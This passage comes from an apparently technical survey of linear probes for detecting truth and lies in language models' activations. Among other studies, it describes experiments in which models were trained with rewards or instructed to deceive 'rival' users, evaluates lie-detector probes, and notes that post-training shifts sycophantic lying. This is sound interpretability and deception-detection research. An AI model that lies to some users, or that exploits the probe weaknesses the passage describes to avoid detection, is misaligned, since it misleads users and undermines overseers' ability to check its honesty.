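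Another control is a baseline that uses only the words in the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes such a baseline for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The baseline counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives common words less weight, and fits the same kind of logistic regression as the probe to the weighted counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a baseline of this type distinguished positive from negative sentiment with an AUROC of 0.83, while a method that used activations reached 0.97. Only the difference between these scores is evidence that the method detects more than vocabulary. The baseline also needs enough labelled data for a fair comparison. For toxic language, its score rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

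*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such a baseline, a word-only classifier, with well-known truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier got 50% of negated translation statements right, which is chance. The published probes got 96% and 99%, so wording can't explain their success. When the classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, its accuracy was 0%. A statement that starts with a big number is usually true in the first set and false in the second, which probably explains the score. The published probe for the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored 7% on the same test, so it may have relied on a similar cue.

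### An early attempt to do without truth labels

Nobody can label "I experience qualia" as true or false, so a method that needs no labels is attractive. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one, *contrast-consistent search*, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on coherence between a statement and its negation.

The method turns each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ ends in "No". The researchers recorded an activation for each text, then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. This should remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between a right and a wrong answer. They then trained a probe $p$ to minimise the average of

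$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could make the first zero by assigning a probability of 0.5 to every answer. Training divides the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so the method can't score below 50%.

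Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one reply, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression trained on truth labels reached 83.7%. The probe looked especially promising when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

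The objection from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is that many other features satisfy the same conditions. Their proof takes only a few lines. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question $q$, such as whether it mentions an animal, with the value 1 or 0. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0 = 0$$

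The loss can't be lower than zero, so a probe for animals is as good by this standard as a probe for truth.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training finds, using film reviews and the model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word instead, some perfectly. In a more realistic test, the added text gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in a text, rather than Alice's opinion itself.

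These experiments planted a conspicuous feature, so they don't show how often the method goes wrong on ordinary data. Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B, without planting a feature. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, even though the method subtracts each group's average activation to hide that difference. At the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04.

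With qualia, the obvious risk is that the probe reads a feature for what an AI assistant is supposed to say. An assistant that is supposed to deny having qualia is also supposed to affirm lacking them, so this feature satisfies both conditions.

### Why early truth probes failed on "not"

Training on truth labels avoids this problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained this way also failed on negation. Probes they trained on the other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts. When they tested the same probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

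A probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score of 37% suggests that the probe was reading a real feature that disagreed with the truth more often than it agreed. One candidate is whether the statement would be true without its "not". Let $t$ be $1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $u$ be the same label for the statement with any negation removed. Then $u = t$ for affirmative statements and $u = -t$ for negated ones, so training on affirmative statements alone can't favour $t$ over $u$.

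Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

Bao and colleagues argue that the models were more at fault than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is plausible, since a model that handles "not" poorly has no consistent truth value for a probe to find. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would pass and still be of little use for checking an answer about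 sound.

### When two labels agree on all the training data

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this kind of ambiguity in a game simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. *Aliasing* means that two candidate labels agree on all the training data, so the data can't show which one a probe has learned.

In the game, the system prompt states the value of a secret flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and tells a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that matches letters to values changes on every trial.

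| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a tester trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels "true value" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so the tester can't tell from that data which of the two the probe reads.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it gave false answers on every rival trial tested. Jayabahu then trained logistic regression probes on the final-layer activation from which the model predicts its answer. A probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials across three training runs of the model. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

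Reversing the probe's scores would turn the 0.006 into 0.994, so the information about the true value is still there. The low score shows only that the probe follows something that is opposite to the true value on rival trials, as the prescribed answer is.

The AUROCs for the two labels must always add up to 1. On ally trials the labels are identical, so training on either one gives the same probe, with the same score $s$ for every trial. Now take two random rival trials, one with a true value of 1 and a score of $s_1$, the other with a true value of 0 and a score of $s_0$. Counting ties as half,

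$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples change places, because a rival should hear 1 when the truth is 0:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Adding the two gives

$$P(s_1 > s_0) + P(s_0 > s_1) + P(s_1 = s_0) = 1$$

since one of the three must happen. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of model and layer, but only to make sure that the software was working.

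The derivation doesn't predict which label a given probe will follow. Some of the ally-trained probes in the study tracked the truth fairly well:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies only | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
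| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had not learned to deceive. They gave rivals the same value every time, which was false about half the time by chance. An overall deception rate hides this, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each true value.

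The result also depends on the layer. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed and Jayabahu plots results by layer, the same kind of probe had a perfect AUROC at some earlier layer and reversed only later. That would make sense if the model first represents the true value and then computes its answer, though probing alone can't establish this.

Other researchers have reported truth or deception probes that score below chance, with AUROCs around 0.37. Jayabahu claims that a below-chance score alone can't show that a model has lost the information, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused those results.

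### Frozen and refitted probes on the same trials

Aliasing also complicates comparisons between prompts. To test whether a new instruction changes what a model represents, a tester can use a frozen probe or train a new one for each instruction. Jayabahu did both with Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, and trained the frozen probe on one of them. All the training data came from ally trials, and the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

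On the other 14 versions, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The largest gap was on one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials from that version, so the usual check would not have distinguished them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation has only two coordinates. One is $c_1 t$, where $t$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the true value, and the other is $c_2 a$, where $a$ does the same for the prescribed answer. The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the strengths of the two signals. On ally trials $a = t$, and a logistic regression that keeps its weights small will weight the coordinates in proportion to $c_1$ and $c_2$. On rival trials $a = -t$, so the score is proportional to

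$$c_1 \cdot c_1 t + c_2 \cdot (-c_2 t) = (c_1^2 - c_2^2)\,t$$

The stronger signal determines how the fitted probe orders rival pairs. Suppose the signal for the true value has strength 1 under both instructions, while the signal for the prescribed answer rises from 0.7 under the first to 1.1 under the second. A refitted probe gives $(1 - 1.21)\,t = -0.21\,t$, which puts every rival pair in the wrong order. The frozen probe, with its old weights, gives $(1 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1.1)\,t = 0.23\,t$, which puts every pair in the right order. Both probes are perfect on ally trials. Nobody has shown that Llama's activations look like this, but it explains how a small change in a prompt could reverse a refitted probe's ordering of rival pairs.

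Refitted scores can also differ widely when the model's behaviour is similar. Under two of the instructions, the model deceived rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can miss information that a refitted probe finds. In another version of the game, where the model had to work out the value itself, a probe frozen from the original game fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A claim of stable structure needs evidence from a frozen probe, because a frozen probe tests whether one particular direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any linear direction does. Reporting both results helps show whether the direction has moved or the information has disappeared.

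### How far the perfect score goes

The most important limit on what the score of 1.000 shows is that the system prompt states the secret value. The probe may have read a copy of that text which the model carried forward, rather than anything the model worked out or, in any useful sense, believed. This limit doesn't apply to a question about sound in a vacuum, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

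Jayabahu tested this with the version in which the model infers the value. A prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the value is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a calculation. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the main result still depends on trials in which the prompt states the value.

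The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as much data, 700 examples against roughly 350. The two labels are identical in ally trials, so adding more of those trials would not have separated them, and the extra data alone is unlikely to explain the change from 0.006 to 1.000. But Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The method also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have.

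Finally, the score doesn't show that the model uses the value. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the direction from the better probe, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the value, because applying the same push on every trial is a crude intervention.

### Choosing examples that separate the labels

The remedy is to include framings in which the rival labels disagree. Before training, a tester should list the properties that a truth probe might be reading instead of truth, write down each one's label for every example, and see which of them match the truth labels throughout. For a probe meant to read whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the list might begin like this:

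| What the probe might read | Where it matches truth | Framing that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The coming word is "Yes" | Plain yes-or-no questions | "Is it impossible for…?", or a letter code that changes each time |
| The statement would be true without its "not" | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
| Most people believe it | Familiar facts | Common misconceptions, such as that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun |
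| The reply that the prompt calls for | Neutral prompts | An instruction to answer every question falsely |

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler traced the failure of earlier probes to training on affirmative statements alone. This mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two directions, and their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements.

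A few disagreements aren't enough. If two labels agree on a share $p$ of the examples, and the tester needs at least $n$ examples on which they differ, the total must be at least

$$N = \frac{n}{1-p}$$

To get 25 disagreements, the tester needs 100 examples if the labels agree 75% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time, and no number is enough if they always agree. The disagreements should include both true and false cases, or the tester can't compute an AUROC on them.

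Lie detectors are especially prone to this problem. Researchers often train them to tell runs with an honest instruction from runs with a deceptive one, and hope that the probe detects lying. Suppose that half the runs have each instruction, and that the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest one and $d_d$ under the deceptive one. The labels "deceptive instruction" and "the model lied" then agree on a share

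$$\frac{(1 - d_h) + d_d}{2}$$

of the runs. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the labels were identical and the probe might have detected only the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of honest runs and 68.8% of deceptive ones, which gives 78.5% agreement and leaves enough disagreements to test the two readings against each other.

Some of the rival labels that Levinstein and Herrmann list, such as "accepted by the scientific community", are almost impossible to separate from truth. A tester would need true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can label those with confidence.

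For questions about the model itself, a tester can separate the truth from what the assistant is supposed to say. If the system prompt tells the model to play a human, the prescribed reply to "Are you a language model?" is "No", but the true answer is still "Yes". If a probe gets such cases right, there is more reason to use it on "I experience qualia". If it then outputs "false", it may be detecting the model's own assessment, or only the prevailing view of AI systems in the training text. Tests on settled facts about the model can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model's assessment and the prevailing view agree on those facts.

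## Carrying the probe to other wordings and tasks

A probe that separates true from false statements in its own test set may still fail when the wording changes. If a model's answer about sound rests on stable structure, a probe for it should keep working when someone rewords or translates the statements about sound, but it doesn't have to work on arithmetic. Applying the probe to "I experience qualia" requires it to carry over from subjects where the correct answers are known to one where they aren't. Failure on a distant task is therefore a serious problem for a verdict about qualia but only a minor one for the claim about sound.

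### Similar directions and successful transfer

Researchers measure transfer in two ways. One is to train a probe in each framing and compute the *cosine similarity* of the two directions:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

One way to compare probes trained on two framings is to compute the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, which is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The other is to freeze the first probe and compute its AUROC on statements in the second framing. Cosine similarity depends only on the weights, while AUROC also depends on where the activations lie, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

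Low cosine similarity between two probes doesn't by itself show that the model has separate structures. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and in both English and French every true statement lies at $(1, 1)$ and every false one at $(-1, -1)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ reads the first coordinate and a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads the second. Both give true statements a score of 1 and false ones a score of −1, so both have a perfect AUROC in each language, yet their cosine similarity is 0. A tester who got the first probe from the English data and the second from the French might conclude that the model has a separate truth variable for each language, although the activations are identical in both.

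High cosine similarity between probe weights doesn't guarantee transfer either. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $m$ be 10 or −10 at random. Suppose activations in a new framing are $(t - 0.2m,\; m)$. The weights $(1, 0.2)$ recover $t$ exactly. The weights $(1, 0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $(1, 0.2)$, but they score true statements −1 or 3 and false ones −3 or 1. Their AUROC is only 0.75.

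A better comparison takes account of how the activations vary. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix in the new framing, the correlation between the scores of the two probes is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

This is 1 in the first example and 0.45 in the second, so it gives the right warning in both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a covariance-aware measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. In its cross-domain experiments and simulations, a linear fit on this measure explained at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

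### The same training data at different layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used both measures at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. They wrote nine sets of statements:

| Kind of task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | "The city of Paris is in France."; "The city of Paris is not in Australia."; two city facts joined by "and" |
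| Counting | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."; the same with five cities; two counts over six cities |
| Arithmetic | Equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" |

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on held-out examples. But on negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it rated "Paris is not in Australia" as false. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same plain statements handled the negated ones well.

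The early probes probably classified each statement as if it had no "not". To check, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 38% and the other about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the direction unaffected by negation explained more. Bürger and colleagues had found both directions at layer 12 and treated that result as general, but they seem to have measured a layer where the model had only partly processed the negation.

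A tester who chooses a layer by accuracy on plain statements could easily pick layer 5, where the probe looks perfect on those statements but fails on every negation. It is safer to use a small set of negated statements to choose the layer and a different set for the final score.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of an instruction by comparing the bare statement with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For recalled facts, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles. For counting and arithmetic, they were more alike in the last layers.

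Cosine similarity alone was a poor predictor of which probes would transfer. Frozen probes for plain and negated city statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers. The counting probes did much worse on the instructed prompts at every layer, even though their directions were more similar in the last layers. The arithmetic probes lost only some of their accuracy.

The instruction also made some probes transfer better between tasks. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC on the recalled facts of 0.96 without an instruction in the prompts and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mostly in probes trained on counting.

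The question at the start of the prompt did not cause the change in direction by itself. When the researchers kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer", the direction was closely aligned with the one from bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright.") followed by "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less far, and didn't produce the same improvement in transfer between tasks.

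One possible explanation is that "Answer:" makes the model prepare a reply. After a bare statement, the model only has to predict the text that follows. After a question and "Answer:", a true statement calls for an affirmative reply and a false one for a negative reply, so the labels "true" and "about to affirm" agree on every example. This is the aliasing problem again. A shared signal for affirming would also explain why a probe trained on sums works so well on cities. The signal couldn't be for one particular word, because instructions that ask for "TRUE or FALSE" gave directions similar to those from other instructions. Adding prompts that ask "Is the following incorrect?" would separate the two labels.

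### Spaces, capitals and paraphrases

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that even superficial changes in how a statement is presented degrade models' representations of truth, across several probing methods, model families and datasets. It concludes that models judge truth by how closely a statement resembles their training text. The representations were no more robust in models that usually answer correctly on standard benchmarks. This counts against the view that a model whose answers vary with the wording always has stable internal knowledge, though a refitted probe might still separate true from false among the altered statements.

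Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, presented each question in eight formats that differed only in spaces and in whether labels such as "Question" were in capitals. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe identified the format with over 99% accuracy from just the four directions along which the final-layer activations varied most. The further apart two formats' activations were, the less often the model gave the same answer to both (rank correlation between −0.31 and −0.64, depending on the task). This relationship was strongest in the middle layers. Of three people who took a version of the test, two gave almost perfectly consistent answers. The third was inconsistent on 16% of questions when the format changed, but on 24% when it stayed the same.

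Kang and colleagues infer that the model doesn't properly separate form from meaning. The link between activation distance and changed answers is some evidence for this, but the probe's 99% accuracy isn't. A model must represent capital letters to copy a heading, and a residual stream can hold that information along some directions and the answer along others. The distance measure they used also weights every direction equally, so it can't show whether a change of format moved the activations along the direction that matters for the answer.

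The kind of movement matters too. Suppose a new prompt adds the same vector $b$ to every activation. A frozen probe's score for a statement with activation $h$ becomes

$$w \cdot (h + b) = w \cdot h + w \cdot b$$

Every score changes by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. If the prompt rotates the activations instead, the order of the scores can change and the frozen probe can fail.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured the kinds of change that prompts cause in a model's activations. They gave three language models the same texts, and three vision-language models the same images, under different pairs of prompts. For each pair, they fitted increasingly flexible maps from one prompt's activations to the other's and tested them on new items. Adding a single vector explained the largest share of the change, but they needed a general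 linear map, which can also mix coordinates, to nearly recover the arrangement of activations that suits the second prompt's task.

They then tested whether the map still works when the question is reworded. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,920 short stories with the prompts "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They fitted each map to a paraphrase of the emotion question and scored it on activations from the original wording. For all three paraphrases, the maps did nearly as well as one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In a vision-language model that answered questions about artistic style, the maps did this well mainly in the deeper layers.

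This is encouraging for stability under paraphrase, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that truth representations are brittle. Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded the instruction but kept the story the same, and they studied emotion and style, not truth. Their score also covers variation in all directions, and truth may account for only a small part of it. In the layer 25 activations that Poulis and colleagues examined, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance for plain city statements and only 1% for one-operation sums. A map could therefore reproduce nearly all the other variation in the activations for a set of sums and still lose the difference between right and wrong ones.

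### When the model has to work something out

A probe can fail when the task changes, even if the subject stays the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on city facts transferred well to two facts joined by "and" and to counting statements about two cities. If a statement says that both listed cities are in France, the model can check each one without counting. A probe trained on the two-city statements transferred poorly to five-city ones, with an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Some information about the correct count was therefore available, but the direction that worked for two cities captured little of it.

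Even the 0.82 was well below the nearly perfect score for two cities. Poulis and colleagues tried lists of intermediate length and found that most of the drop came with the third city. Scores fell similarly on sums. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums, though even probes trained on three-operation sums did poorly on them.

These low scores are weak evidence against stable structure, because the labels record the right answer rather than the model's answer. If a model can't count or calculate before the end of the sentence, it has no correct result for a probe to find. The researchers didn't record the models' answers, so we can't tell which statements the models could judge correctly. The harder statements were also longer, so length could also explain the low scores. Testers should check that the model answers the new questions correctly before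 they interpret a failure to transfer.

### The dispute over a general truth direction

Two papers reach almost opposite conclusions about whether probes transfer between tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, find that probes are specific to the task they were trained on. Bao and colleagues (2025) find that probes trained on simple statements also work on exam questions, trivia, and questions about a supplied passage.

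Azizian and colleagues had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the answering model's activations whether its answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but did much worse between other pairs, especially when one of the pair was mathematics.

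Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper loosely calls near-orthogonal. The main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, represents each token with 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$, positive or negative. A similarity of 0.3 would be 18 times that. Cosine similarity also predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59, so it explained about 35% of the variation.

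The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 coordinates, and found that probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weak evidence that the probes read different information, because two sparse probes can read the same information from entirely different coordinates. In the right-angle example, the method could choose either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, since it penalises the sum of the absolute weights and that sum is the same for both.

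Their transfer results are harder to dismiss. Probes trained on six of the datasets together did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh alone. The researchers then combined the six separate directions in the proportions that best fit the seventh dataset, but the combined direction still did worse. If all the probes had been detecting the same information in different coordinates, they should have transferred well.

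Both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain their disagreement. The difference in tasks explains more of it. Bao and colleagues trained their probes on statements people had written and labelled, so the probes had to detect whether a sentence the model was reading was true. Their exam test used a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, both taken from the exam itself. Probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on these answers than probes trained on the exam.

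The other paper's probes had to predict the model's own mistakes. If a model sincerely gets a date wrong, a perfect probe for what the model takes to be true should rate the answer as true, but the answer is labeled "incorrect". To predict that label, a probe has to find signs that the model is guessing or has slipped up. There is little reason to expect these signs to be the same for an obscure date and a long calculation.

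One result from Bao and colleagues fits this explanation. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.29% were correct. A probe trained on simple statements rated 80.26% of all the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. It follows that only about 20% of the answers it rejected were correct, so the probe was useful as a filter. But it also follows that the probe accepted about 65% of the wrong answers:

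$$\frac{0.8026 \times (1 - 0.6406)}{1 - 0.5529} \approx 0.65$$

Many of these may be wrong answers that the model represented as true, though the probe may simply have missed others.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that both camps are partly right, because models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. It also finds that post-training moves sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of untruth. So if a model denies having qualia because its trainers rewarded the denial, its activations may resemble those for sycophantic answers more than those for false statements about cities. A probe trained on statements about cities could then miss the untruth, if the denial is untrue.

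### Adding premises

A sentence placed before a statement can also move the statement along a truth direction, and it should when it affects how likely the statement is to be true. For example, "There is no air between the satellites" makes it more likely that a microphone on one satellite won't pick up an alarm on the other. An irrelevant sentence, such as "Surat is in India", should leave the probe's output unchanged.

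*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested this with three probing methods on four models, using error scores based on how supporting and contradicting contexts should change a statement's probability. The models took relevant context into account, but contexts that should have been irrelevant still changed the probabilities by a sizeable amount. In an intervention, the position of a premise along the direction partly determined the position of a related conclusion. This suggests that the model uses something along that direction when it relates the two sentences, which a probe's accuracy could not have shown.

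Bao and colleagues seem to have found less sensitivity to context. They put five worked examples before each exam question, and their probes told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. The two findings are compatible, because Bao and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which doesn't change if wrong examples lower the scores of right and wrong answers by the same amount. A tester who wants to know whether context affects a particular statement would need to compare that statement's score with and without the context.

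### Two kinds of lost belief

The experiment by Dies and colleagues on made-up statements looks like a direct comparison of internal and behavioural stability. In one part, they relabelled these statements as true in a probe's training data, and in the other, they put 100 of them into the prompt. The table gives the results across all the models, with the percentages of accepted statements calculated from the paper's counts.

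| | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probing:** true statements accepted at first | 94% | 77% | 70% |
| Lost, out of all true statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Lost, out of those accepted at first | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| **Prompting:** true statements accepted at first | 61% | 41% | 40% |
| Lost, out of all true statements | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Lost, out of those accepted at first | 59.2% | 65.7% | 52.9% |

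City statements look the most stable under probing but the least stable under prompting. Dies and colleagues suggest this is partly because a model can only withdraw a statement it has already accepted, and the models accepted more of the city statements under prompting. Cities no longer stand out when withdrawals are measured as a share of the statements initially accepted.

Some of the changes in the prompting results could come from models choosing unreliably between answer letters. They had to choose *a* for true, *b* for false or *c* for neither, and some were base models without chat training. Even before they saw any made-up sentences, they accepted only 61% of true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India." For word meanings, the models stopped accepting 21.4% of the true statements but began to accept another 16.7%, a net loss of less than five percentage points.

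The prompting part also had no run with 100 ordinary true sentences, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes just from the prompt being long and odd. The fictional statements, the closest thing to a control, caused losses of 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%. That leaves between 2.5 and 10.2 points that might be due to the entities being unfamiliar.

The probing part did have a control, in which the researchers labelled random vectors as true. For cities, this caused a loss of 1.8%, almost as much as the 2.1% from made-up statements. For word meanings, the control caused a loss of 2.6% and made-up statements caused a loss of 32.7%, so the effect of made-up statements is real there.

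Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity governs stability in both activations and behaviour, but the two parts of their study measure different things. The 32.7% describes where a new boundary falls among fixed activations. Only the prompting part changes the model's input, and therefore its activations, so the 21.4% describes answers that changed after the model read something different.

For a matching test, a researcher would train the probe on statements without added text and then freeze it. The researcher would then put the 100 made-up sentences before "The city of Surat is located in India", record the new activations and apply the frozen probe. If the probe still classified the statement as true but the model stopped choosing *a*, the change would probably lie in how the model produces its reply. If the probe's score also fell, the researcher would next refit the probe.

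## When the role or the conversation changes

A tester can also put a whole conversation before a question, or give the model a character to play, and then apply a frozen probe. When Lampinen and colleagues did this with conversations, their truth probe kept working on unrelated facts but reversed on the topic under discussion. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and found that the models' truth representations barely changed. The experiments differed in several ways that might explain these seemingly contradictory results, and researchers have tested only some of those differences.

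### Actors, authors and characters

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chat model as playing a role, continuing a dialogue as the character described in it would. In their account, the description starts as a few lines in a hidden preamble, and the conversation can add to or overwrite it, so a user may change the character without meaning to. At any point, the model could continue as any of the many characters that fit the text so far, and each reply rules some of them out.

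If this account is right, a model's answers should change mainly on questions where its possible characters would disagree. A polite assistant and a machine that has discovered its own inner life would both say that sound needs a medium, but they would disagree about qualia. The account makes no prediction about activations, because Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly. They were also writing about base models and were unsure how well the account would hold after chat training.

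They do suggest a behavioural way to distinguish three kinds of false answer. If a model is making something up, regenerating its reply should produce very different answers. If its weights contain outdated information, the answers should hardly vary, so a model trained before the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as champions. The answers of a model playing a liar may hardly vary either, but a good liar adapts to the listener. A crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester who plays both buyers can expose the lie. The method would miss a character who tells everyone the same falsehood, and an assistant's denial of qualia, if false, would probably be of that kind.

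*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat-trained models. A model first learns to imitate the many people and characters in its training text, and chat training then refines one of them, the Assistant. This is a reason to expect a fairly stable default character, but conversations can still weaken it. The paper cites research in which emotional conversations moved a model's activations away from the region typical of the Assistant, and its replies became less like the Assistant's.

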